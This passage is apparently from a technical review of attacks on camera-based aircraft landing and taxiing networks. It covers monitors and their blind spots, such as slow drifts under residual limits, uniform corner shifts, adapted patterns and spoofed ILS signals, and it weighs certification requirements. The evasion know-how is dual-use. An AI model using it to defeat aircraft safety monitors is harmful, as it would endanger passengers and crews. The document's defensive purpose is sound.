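Suppose these are 9.5 m and 3.2 m, which makes s about 10 m. If the camera places the aircraft 30 m to the right of the prediction, d is 3. With normally distributed errors, d exceeds 3 in a healthy system only 0.27% of the time, so the computer might reject the estimate. But at ten estimates a second, a limit of 3 would reject a good estimate about every 37 seconds. A limit of 4 would reject one about every 26 minutes, but would let errors of up to 40 m through.

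A slow drift can stay under either limit because the computer uses each accepted vision estimate to correct its own position. With these standard deviations, each correction moves the computer's position about a tenth of the way toward the camera's. If an attack shifts the vision estimate another meter every second, and the computer checks it once a second, the prediction follows about 10 m behind, and the residual never exceeds one standard deviation. After 40 seconds, roughly the time from 3 km out to touchdown, the computer's position is wrong by 31 m, which is more than half the width of a 45 m runway.

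Averaging the residuals over 40 seconds would expose this drift, because the average is 7.8 m, nearly five times its normal spread. But a slower drift of 0.3 m per second would still move the position by about 9 m, and its average residual would be only 2.3 m, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

The check also depends on an accurate σᵥ. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* describes a landing system that feeds its vision estimates into a Kalman filter, which weights each source by its stated uncertainty. These uncertainties therefore need to be calibrated, meaning that they match the spread of the actual errors. An attack that shifts the position estimate without raising σᵥ is far more dangerous than one that also raises it. If σᵥ rose to 40 m, a 30 m error would pass the check easily, but the filter would give the estimate so little weight that the position would move by less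 than half a meter.

### A landing monitor borrowed from satellite navigation

Satellite receivers usually pick up signals from more satellites than they need, so they can check whether all the signals fit a single position, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to the four runway corners.

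Their network estimates each corner's position in the image, with a standard deviation for each coordinate. After the usual pose estimation, which gives uncertain corners less weight, the monitor calculates where the corners should appear from the estimated position and compares them with the network's corners. In simplified form, it computes

T = Σ (gap / σ)²

over all eight image coordinates. Fitting the position and attitude uses up six of them, which leaves two independent checks. If the errors are normal and the uncertainties correct, the chance that T exceeds a limit t is e^(−t/2). A limit of about 23 would therefore reject one good image in 100,000.

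Valentin and colleagues trained three versions of the network on 10,093 LARD images and tested them on 1,261 others. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels. They split the images at random, so views of the same runway almost certainly appear in both groups, and the errors might be larger at an unfamiliar airport.

To test the monitor, they simulated a network that places the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The values of T for these faulty cases were clearly separated from the normal ones, which closely followed the theoretical distribution. They tested only this one large error, did not include an attack, and published no detection or false-alarm rates. The printed algorithm reverses the last comparison, so it would reject likely values and accept unlikely ones, but the text describes the test correctly.

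Small calibration errors have a large effect on false alarms. The researchers suggest increasing the stated standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, T would be 1.44 times too large, and a limit of 23 would reject about one good image in 3,000 instead of one in 100,000. A one-minute approach at 30 images a second produces 1,800 images. If errors were independent between images, nearly half of all approaches would have a false alarm without the correction, and about 2% with it. Real errors tend to persist from image to image, which would concentrate the alarms in fewer approaches.

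### When one pattern moves every corner

The simulated fault was easy to detect because a runway 184 m too short doesn't look like the real runway from any position. An attacker would instead want wrong corners that fit a different position perfectly. If all four corners move ten pixels to the right, the image looks almost exactly as it would if the aircraft had turned 0.1 degrees to the left. The solver reports the turn, the gaps stay near zero, and the monitor accepts the result. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor cannot detect a fault when the errors of all the points are perfectly correlated.

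*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* shows how far redundancy can help. It calculates a protection level, which is a limit that undetected position errors stay within, except for a stated small risk. The limit would be infinite if the fault could take any form, so the method has to assume a maximum number of faulty points. With four corners, it can cover a fault in only one, because at least three good points are needed to determine the aircraft's position and attitude.

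The simulated example uses a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with a typical error of one pixel. At 2 km, the protection level along the approach exceeds 700 m. The protection levels for sideways position and height are between 24 and 52 m, so an aircraft could be over the runway's edge while the system reported it on the centerline. In practice, the system would compare the protection levels with the largest errors that are safe for the landing and declare itself unavailable if they were higher.

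At 1 km, using 30 points instead of four reduces the protection level along the approach from over 400 m to under 26 m. This improvement assumes that the points fail independently, each in one image in 10,000. Two or more of four corners would then fail together in about six images in 100 million, which is negligible compared with the total risk budget of one in 100,000. But a patch of glare, a mistaken runway or a single pattern can move many points at once. If such a common cause occurred in one image in 100,000, it could use up the whole budget.

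The stated overall risk also doesn't apply when an attacker causes a fault on purpose, because the calculation assumes that faults are rare. That assumption is why the method's budget allows the check to miss a single-corner fault at the limit of detection about 1.25% of the time.

Data from outside the image can provide a check that additional runway points cannot. If inertial sensors supply the aircraft's attitude, the solver can no longer attribute an equal sideways shift of all the corners to a turn. Treating the shift as sideways movement would leave a detectable misfit, because real movement seen from 3 km would shift the near corners of a 3 km runway twice as far as the far ones.

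In the simulation, knowing the attitude reduced the protection level at 2 km to below 140 m along the approach and about 2.5 m sideways. However, the analysis treats the attitude as exact. A heading error of 0.1 degrees corresponds to 3.5 m sideways at 2 km, which exceeds the sideways protection level.

### Recognizing taxiing failures in advance

Another approach is to train a second network to recognize images that lead to accidents. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, did this for simulated taxiing with TaxiNet. They calculated which combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud would take the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds. They then rendered an image for each sampled combination and labeled it safe or unsafe.

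The detector learned from 240,000 morning and night images of three runways. The test used 120,000 evening images, which included two new runways. The researchers first used an ordinary decision threshold and then a stricter one, set by conformal prediction to catch at least 99.5% of unsafe images in conditions like those of the calibration data. The results for clear evenings were:

| Runway | Unsafe images caught, ordinary | All images correct, ordinary | Unsafe images caught, strict | All images correct, strict |
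|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 98.8% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | 99.4% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark (new) | 95.3% | 94.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco (new) | 99.4% | 84.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |

At San Francisco, the strict detector missed almost no unsafe images but raised false alarms on nearly 28% of the images. At Newark it fell short of 99.5%, which does not contradict the guarantee, because the calibration data included neither that runway nor evening light.

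Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to predict failures from the size of TaxiNet's error. Some images produced a large error, but the controller later recovered and the aircraft stayed on the runway. Others produced a small error that pushed the aircraft into positions where the next errors were worse. Changing the error threshold did not fix this, because the error in one image does not determine what the camera will capture next.

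Checking for disagreement between networks worked no better. The researchers trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting values and treated strong disagreement as a warning. In some dangerous positions all five agreed on a wrong answer, and they sometimes disagreed near the center of the runway, where there was no danger. It is unsurprising that networks of the same design, trained for the same task, make some of the same errors. The comparison consists mainly of maps of safe and unsafe positions and gives no detection rates for these alternatives, so it doesn't show how often they fail.

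When the detector raises an alarm, another controller takes over. One version steers by a simulated GPS position with an error of about 1 m. Another reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image, which cut the share of starting conditions that led off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%. This braking is so gentle that, at 25 images a second, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop, which may be too far if it is already heading for the edge.

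The study did not test a deliberate attack. The detector uses the same camera image as TaxiNet, so one pattern could mislead both. This happened without an attacker when yellow lines on a test runway caused TaxiNet to fail. The detector predicted those failures poorly because its training runways had no yellow lines.

### Correcting known mistakes with a table

A detector may miss an unfamiliar failure, but a system with a limited number of possible inputs can be tested on all of them. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied collision-avoidance software that uses another aircraft's position and motion to choose an instruction, such as a turn or a climb. The correct instructions are already in a table, but the full table is too large for current aircraft computers. A small neural network can reproduce most of it in much less memory.

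The safety net is a second, much smaller table of the inputs for which the network gives the wrong instruction. The software checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the data, and the small table corrected the rest. Together, the network and small table used almost a thousand times less memory than the original for horizontal maneuvers, and more than ten times less for vertical ones. Both systems are simplified research versions.

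The guarantee covers every point on a fixed grid of inputs, but not the values in between. Christensen and colleagues note that an earlier safety net covered continuous ranges, but only for constant speeds and a single time to closest approach.

No table can list the correct response to every possible camera image. Even the small TaxiNet, which takes 128 gray pixels with 256 levels each, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible input images, and nobody knows the correct answers for all of them. A safety net can ensure that the software responds correctly to an intruder reported 2 km ahead, but if an attack has made the detector miss the intruder or report it in the wrong place, the software's response will be based on false information.

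### Attacks adapted to consistency checks

Tests of the umbrella attack on drones that follow people show how much less effective a check can become once the attacker knows about it. Xie and colleagues evaluated two published defenses on recorded videos. PercepGuard analyzes how the tracking box moves and changes shape over ten frames, and raises an alarm if the pattern doesn't resemble a pedestrian's. VOGUES compares the tracking box with the output of a separate object detector and checks whether the person's posture changes plausibly.

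The researchers then optimized new umbrella patterns to shrink the box while also satisfying each defense. The alarm rates, averaged over four trackers, were:

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Harmless umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Ordinary attack | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack adapted to the defense | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard detected most ordinary attacks but almost none of the adapted ones. VOGUES still flagged more than half of the adapted attacks, but it flagged harmless umbrellas even more often. If someone is holding an umbrella, a VOGUES alarm is therefore slight evidence against an adapted attack. Adapting the patterns lowered their scores for shrinking the box by about ten percentage points at most, and raised them for one tracker.

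The high alarm rate for harmless umbrellas may not be typical of VOGUES. Xie and colleagues had to adapt the method because it was designed to track several objects, and they had to train a replacement for a network its developers did not release. For the adapted attacks, they assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the tracker and the defense. They did not show that these patterns work on commercial drones, where only the less sophisticated human-like pattern had succeeded.

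They tested a third defense, VisionGuard, in simulation. It predicts the drone's motion and raises an alarm when the actual motion differs by more than a set threshold. The attack went undetected at every threshold they tried, even those at which normal tracking triggered an alarm. A drone that flies smoothly toward an umbrella is moving as its controller commands, so its motion gives little sign of an attack. The test used only one attack sequence and one normal sequence, each about 13 seconds long.

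### Two sensors that are wrong together

Adding a different kind of sensor makes an attack harder if a pattern that fools the camera has no effect on the new sensor. Paint on flat pavement does not change the shape that lidar measures, but a three-dimensional object can affect both sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that driving software that combines camera and lidar data failed to detect them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several objects and fusion methods. In simulated drives with industry-grade software, the car hit the object every time. The researchers also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real sensors. The study did not involve aircraft.

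Radio navigation signals can also be faked. An instrument landing system guides an aircraft to the runway with radio signals that the receiver does not authenticate. *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems* (Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues, 2019) showed with aviation-grade receivers that false signals could control the displayed deviation from the correct course. In a flight simulator, false signals caused automatic landings to touch down between 18 and more than 50 m from the intended point. The attacks were tested in a laboratory and a simulator, not on aircraft in flight.

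Suppose a false landing signal is 30 m to one side and the camera is correct. With a normal spread of 10 m, the residual is again 3, but a check designed to trust the radio would now reject the correct source. Comparing two sources can reveal a disagreement but not which source is wrong. A third source can identify the wrong one, unless the attacker has falsified two of the three in the same way. That attack is much harder because a visual pattern and a false radio signal would have to produce matching errors throughout the approach.

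### When vision is the backup

An airline may want camera guidance mainly for airports without advanced ground equipment, or when satellite signals are jammed. In those cases, the ground or satellite signals needed to check the camera's output may be missing.

Inertial sensors still work, but their errors accumulate. A typical airliner system drifts by about one nautical mile per hour, or half a meter per second. After ten minutes without correction, its position could be off by about 300 m, so a 30 m disagreement with the camera would be almost no evidence that the camera was wrong. The sensors can still catch a sudden jump in the camera's position estimate, but a sideways drift of half a meter per second would look like ordinary inertial error. Over the last 3 km, that drift would add up to about 22 m, enough to reach the edge of a 45 m runway.

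Some checks still work without satellite signals. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground, inertial sensors supply the attitude, and the runway's dimensions are known. Together, these constrain the aircraft's height and the runway's apparent shape more tightly than the aircraft's sideways position. A pilot who can see the runway can also judge the alignment, but this check is unavailable in fog or when no pilot is on board.

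Under these conditions, rejecting a good estimate has worse consequences. An aircraft with working satellite navigation can ignore the camera for a few seconds. If the camera is the last precise source, a rejection may force the crew to abandon the landing and try elsewhere. An attacker who wants only to disrupt traffic could then try to trigger the monitor, and would need an implausible image rather than a convincing false one.

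Frequent false alarms also put pressure on operators to loosen the checks. Denney and Pai (2024) examine this in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, using the example of an aircraft that taxis by camera. Its safeguards include a runtime monitor, redundant equipment, a switch away from the vision system and emergency braking. An operator might delay the switch, or allow larger deviations from the centerline, to move aircraft off the runway sooner. If nothing goes wrong, the change appears harmless even though the risk has increased, and the operator may relax the safeguards further.

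A lack of accidents would be weak evidence that the looser limits are safe. The example assumes a target of no more than one runway excursion per million taxi operations. If the true rate rose to a hundred times that, an operator would still have about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an excursion. Denney and Pai therefore propose tracking the safeguards themselves, for instance by counting how often the vision system fails to disengage when it should.

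## Whether certification should demand worst-case robustness

Regulators approve aircraft equipment based on evidence, and the defenses described above produce three kinds: mathematical proofs, test results, and arguments that other equipment will catch an error. European and American regulators agree that neural networks need evidence beyond what ordinary software standards require, but they have not settled how much of that evidence should address the worst case.

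### What the official texts ask for

The most detailed official text is EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). It is guidance, not law, and sets objectives and, where practicable, suggests "anticipated" ways to meet them. Objective LM-12 covers stability under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain. Objective LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. A manufacturer should test edge cases inside the domain, such as snow and fog, cases outside it, and "adversarial" cases. EASA uses "adversarial" for any test that doesn't come from the requirements but might upset the expected behavior, whether or not it involves an attacker.

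LM-13 does not require a proof. EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations, which cover only the region around particular inputs. It suggests using these methods to find harmful inputs, which the manufacturer can then add to the training data.

A matching objective, IMP-10, applies to the network in the form that runs on the aircraft. Its suggested tests include edge cases and cases outside the domain but not adversarial ones. This omission is a weakness because converting a network for an onboard computer can change which patterns fool it. Hanfeld and colleagues saw this with their flying patches when they rounded a drone network's parameters. EASA asks manufacturers to verify that conversion preserves the network's properties, but this helps only if they count resistance to attack as one of those properties.

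EASA covers deliberate attacks in a separate group of security objectives. The manufacturer should consider small input changes that cause large output changes, which EASA calls "evasion", as well as tampering with training data and attempts to learn about the network by querying it. It should then document its countermeasures and verify that they work. EASA concedes that no protection has proved effective in all cases, and warns that protection may weaken faster than in conventional equipment. It therefore wants these systems to fail safely when an unforeseen attack succeeds.

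The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out a strategy without detailed certification rules. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the two authorities from the manufacturers' perspective and lists seven principles in the roadmap, such as starting with low-risk uses and initially approving only networks that stop learning before deployment. None of these principles addresses deliberate attacks. The FAA decides case by case what evidence to require, and its first notable case was a Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruise altitudes to pilots.

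In meetings with industry, the FAA has also named properties that a manufacturer should specify and demonstrate. One is sensitivity, the change in a network's output when its input changes slightly. Its value as evidence depends on which changes the manufacturer tries. Sensitivity to random noise is a poor guide to an attack because random changes largely cancel out. Suppose an output depends equally on 128 pixels, and each pixel can move up or down by the same small amount. Random changes would typically move the output about one-eleventh as far as the worst pattern would. With three million pixel values, they would move it about 1/1,700 as far.

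Both authorities expect to draw on a joint standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are writing, called ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. As of late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with publication planned for December 31, 2026. The committee had earlier aimed for June. According to the committee's presentation of Draft 7, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only networks that stay fixed after training, at assurance level C or below, and excludes information security. The committee approved a security subgroup in July 2025, and the subgroup's report is also still a draft.

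According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's main objection to the standard is that it focuses on how engineers develop a network rather than how the finished network performs. A worst-case test of the finished network would partly address that objection.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches aviation

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their security measures must address adversarial examples "where appropriate", but the article sets no perturbation budget and no limit on the resulting error. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, covers technical and organizational measures against the same threats.

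The article applies to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. Under the amendment, the authorities must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write rules for AI safety components. The duty therefore falls on the rule-makers, and manufacturers will follow the aviation rules that result. Neither article specifies a method, so EASA could probably accept tests instead of proofs.

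EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that respond to the Act. The specifications are generic, and EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal would link them to existing aviation regulations. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reported that the second proposal would come in 2026, but EASA's (2026) summary of recent work for a September conference does not list it. Until the specifications are linked to those regulations, EASA can apply the concept paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions.

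Issue 02 covers only systems that assist people or work under their oversight, so it does not cover unsupervised automated taxiing. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 that would extend the guidance to operations in which the person responsible is remote or absent. The comment period closed on August 12.

### Why failure rates do not fit an attacker

For large aircraft, the usual limit on a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. The limit is looser for less severe failures, at about one per 100,000 hours for the "major" failures associated with level C. The first edition of ED-324 therefore could not support a network whose failure alone might destroy an aircraft. The designer would first have to add equipment that makes such a failure less severe.

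These limits are averages. If c stands for a condition, such as a type of lighting or a mark on the pavement, the overall failure rate is

R = Σ P(c) · P(failure | c),

where P(c) is how often the condition occurs and P(failure | c) is the chance of failure when it does. A dangerous condition can stay within the limit if it is rare enough. An attacker changes P(c).

Suppose a certain mark across the centerline makes a taxiing aircraft leave the pavement half the time, but occurs by chance in only one taxi operation in 100 million. It then causes one excursion per 200 million operations, far below the target of one per million in Denney and Pai's example. If someone paints the mark on purpose, the next aircraft to pass has a 50% chance of leaving the pavement, 500,000 times the target. The network and the manufacturer's measurements from before certification are the same in both cases.

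Dividing the target among conditions doesn't solve this. Denney and Pai consider taxiing at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility. If 10% of operations take place in those conditions, they would allow one excursion per 100,000 of them. Those 100,000 operations correspond to a million overall, so that one excursion uses up the whole allowance. More importantly, this method permits more risk in rarer conditions, and an attacker can wait for those conditions.

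Redundancy calculations have the same weakness. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. If one pattern misleads both, their failures are not independent and the two rates can't be multiplied. SAE International and EUROCAE treat the sensors that feed a network as hardware with random faults, but a camera that accurately records a misleading pattern has no fault.

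There is no record of attacks on these systems from which an authority could estimate how often they will happen. A requirement against attack therefore has to say that if someone makes a change of a stated kind and size, the aircraft must stay within a stated limit. The dispute is about which changes to include and what counts as evidence.

### Requiring proven bounds

Mangal, Leino and colleagues, who defend pixel-based proofs, regard provable resistance to small changes as a minimum for a safety-critical network. For collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues go further and want a guarantee of the correct instruction at every point on a grid covering the operational design domain. They write in their abstract that EASA requires this, but in their introduction they describe built-in protection against wrong outputs as exceeding EASA's requirements. EASA's concept paper supports the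 version in the introduction. Their guarantee also depends on a complete table of correct answers, which does not exist for camera images.

The best objection to a pixel budget is that it corresponds to no physical event, and a larger budget would not fix this. Suppose a taxiway's pavement has a brightness of 120 on the 0-to-255 scale and its centerline 180. Rain might darken the whole scene by 30 steps and leave the line easy to see. A budget of 30 steps per pixel would cover that change, but it would also let an attacker erase the line by brightening the pavement and darkening the line until both are at 150. No network could pass that test, because nothing in the image would show where the line had been. Any budget that a network could meet would therefore be too small to cover the rain.

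The objection rules out arbitrary pixel changes as a certification requirement, but certification could still require proof of robustness to more limited changes. For example, a manufacturer can vary a single brightness value for the whole image, and the line stays visible throughout the range. Kouvaros and colleagues obtained a definite answer for every image when they varied brightness this way. It is reasonable to require proofs for such changes today. Extending the requirement to shadows, spray or a new marking would effectively ban the function for now, because nobody can yet describe those changes with a few numbers that a verifier can handle.

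### Requiring a worst-case search

Theau and Ducoffe propose searching the conditions that an aircraft could actually meet. Their requirement has the form

max E(θ) ≤ E_safe, for all θ in Θ,

where θ is a set of physical quantities, such as roll and contrast, Θ is the range allowed for them, E is the resulting position error and E_safe is the largest error that is still safe. This is much closer to an aircraft requirement than a pixel budget is, since both the conditions and the error have physical units. They present the search as a way to find weak regions before formal verification, so they do not see it as a rival to proof.

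GeoRobust, Theau and Ducoffe's global search method, cannot prove that no failure exists. It is certain to find the worst case only as the number of tests grows without limit, and only if the position error never jumps. Theau and Ducoffe also state this guarantee for a system that already stays within the safety limit. The guarantee is therefore weakest for unsafe systems, where the manufacturer needs it most.

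Random testing supports a modest statistical claim. If 3,000 randomly chosen runs produce no failure, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the system fails in less than 0.1% of conditions. A directed search finds failures faster, but its runs are not a random sample, so finding none does not establish a similar limit on the failure rate. A grid covers the range of conditions systematically, but the number of runs grows quickly with each condition added. Ten values for each of six conditions require a million runs, and a failure can still lie between two grid points.

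Conventional flight testing does not prove the absence of failure either, but authorities accept it together with other evidence. The more serious limitation is the choice of Θ. A manufacturer is unlikely to list forged markings in its operational design domain, so unless the authority adds such changes to the search, it will find failures caused by bad weather but miss those caused by an attacker. The authority could add them under EASA's category of adversarial cases, which need not come from the requirements.

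### Treating attacks as a security matter

The SAE and EUROCAE committee left information security out of ED-324, which in practice leaves attacks for others to address. EASA partly does the same. It asks for adversarial tests of the network but handles attackers through a security risk assessment of the product. The case for this approach is that an attacker targets the aircraft, not the network. Fences, inspections, other sensors and the crew all affect whether an attack succeeds, and a manufacturer can improve some of them more cheaply than it can improve the network.

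Existing airworthiness rules on information security deal with "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft systems, but painting a line on a taxiway involves no electronic interaction. If safety engineers assume that nobody is attacking and security engineers look only for electronic intrusion, neither group will consider this attack. EASA's evasion objective could close this gap, but only if manufacturers apply it to physical objects as well as altered data.

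The harder objection is that the other safeguards may share the network's weakness. EASA asks manufacturers to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. But two systems can have uncorrelated errors on a million ordinary images and still both fail on a pattern that an attacker designed to fool them. Even without an attacker, TaxiNet and the network that Chakraborty and colleagues trained to catch its failures both failed on yellow lines. A security argument that relies on a cross-check therefore needs a test in which the attacker knows about the cross-check and tries to fool both systems.

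An aircraft certificate cannot require an airport to inspect its pavement, but EASA's rulemaking could, because its terms of reference include the regulations on aerodromes and on information security in aviation organizations.

### An example requirement for taxiing

Taxiing suits a worked example because a stationary aircraft is usually safe. Denney and Pai rate running off the side of a runway at low speed at the second-lowest of five severity levels, so a taxi function might also fit within the level C limit. The following values are illustrative and do not come from any authority. Boeing set the 1.5 m limit for TaxiNet.

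| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Function | Follow a painted centerline at up to 5 m/s with a pilot on board |
| Light and weather | Civil twilight to full sun, clear to overcast, dry or wet pavement, up to moderate rain, visibility of at least 800 m |
| Pavement | Gaps in the line of up to 10 m, crossing lines, old paint, the aircraft's own shadow |
| Starting position | Within 1 m of the line and 5 degrees of its direction |
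| Permitted cross-track error | 1.5 m in every listed condition |
| Permitted error under attack | 2.5 m, with the aircraft stopped |
| Attack to consider | Any added pattern of up to 10 m² on the pavement |
| Fallback | Disconnect camera steering, brake and alert the pilot |

The vehicle limit has to become a limit on the network's output. With the steering law of the small TaxiNet, a constant position error of e meters and a constant heading error of h degrees leave the aircraft about e + 0.6h meters from the line. If the controller itself needs 0.5 m of the allowance, the network must keep

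|e + 0.6h| ≤ 1.0 m

whenever its errors persist. An error of 0.4 m combined with 1 degree in the same direction would use up the allowance. Larger errors are tolerable in single images, so a test of the whole loop has to supplement this limit.

The 2.5 m limit is based on how far the aircraft drifts before the fallback stops it. Suppose an independent check raises the alarm when the aircraft is 1.5 m off the line and pointing 5 degrees away from it. The system takes one second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². The aircraft travels 5 m before braking and about 6 m while braking, which carries it another 1 m sideways, to 2.5 m off the line. At 15 degrees it would drift almost 3 m, so the check must also monitor the heading.

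That check needs a position accurate to a few tenths of a meter. If the satellite position has a typical error of 1 m, as in the simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues, a deviation of 1.5 m is hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. The fallback should also stop the aircraft if the precise position is lost, perhaps because someone is jamming the signal. Otherwise an attacker could disable the check and then mislead the camera.

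The evidence would start with an ordinary failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the aircraft leaves the pavement no more than once per million operations, the manufacturer would need three million independent operations without an excursion. Only a simulator can supply that many, so the manufacturer would also have to show on real pavement that the simulator's images cause the same network errors as a real camera's. The best retrained version of TaxiNet left the runway in 0.5% of runs, 5,000 times the target, although those runs began from more extreme positions.

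Each of the three positions would add something to this baseline:

| Position | What it would add | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proven bounds | A proof, for a large set of images, that the output stays within 1.0 m of the truth over a stated range of brightness and contrast | Shadows, rain, altered markings and patches |
| Worst-case search | A closed-loop search of all the listed conditions by at least two methods, with no deviation beyond 1.5 m | Failures that neither method finds, and attacks unless the search includes them |
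| Whole-system security | Patterns optimized against the camera and its cross-check together, with the aircraft stopping within 2.5 m, plus pavement inspections | Attacks larger or more complex than the stated ones |

A proof of worst-case robustness is the narrowest addition to the certification requirements. It should bound the error relative to the aircraft's true position, not relative to the network's output on the unaltered image.

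The search would probably change the design most. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet struggled on clear afternoons because of the aircraft's own shadow, and a search of the listed conditions should expose such a fault. The manufacturer could then retrain the network or exclude clear afternoons from the operational design domain. Excluding them is easier but makes the function less useful, and the system would need a reliable way to recognize the excluded conditions. The manufacturer should run the search on the network as installed, with its final number format, and repeat the worst cases with a real camera.

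The attack test is deliberately less strict than the search because no current training method or proof can ensure that the network ignores every 10 m² pattern. Requiring the aircraft to stop in time is achievable and matches EASA's advice that these systems should fail safely. Under this standard, an attacker could still halt traffic with a bucket of paint, and the authority would have to judge whether that is acceptable.

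A landing function could use the same structure, but its fallback would be to abandon the approach, because the aircraft cannot stop. The requirement would need to state the lowest height at which an alarm from the cross-check still leaves time to do this.
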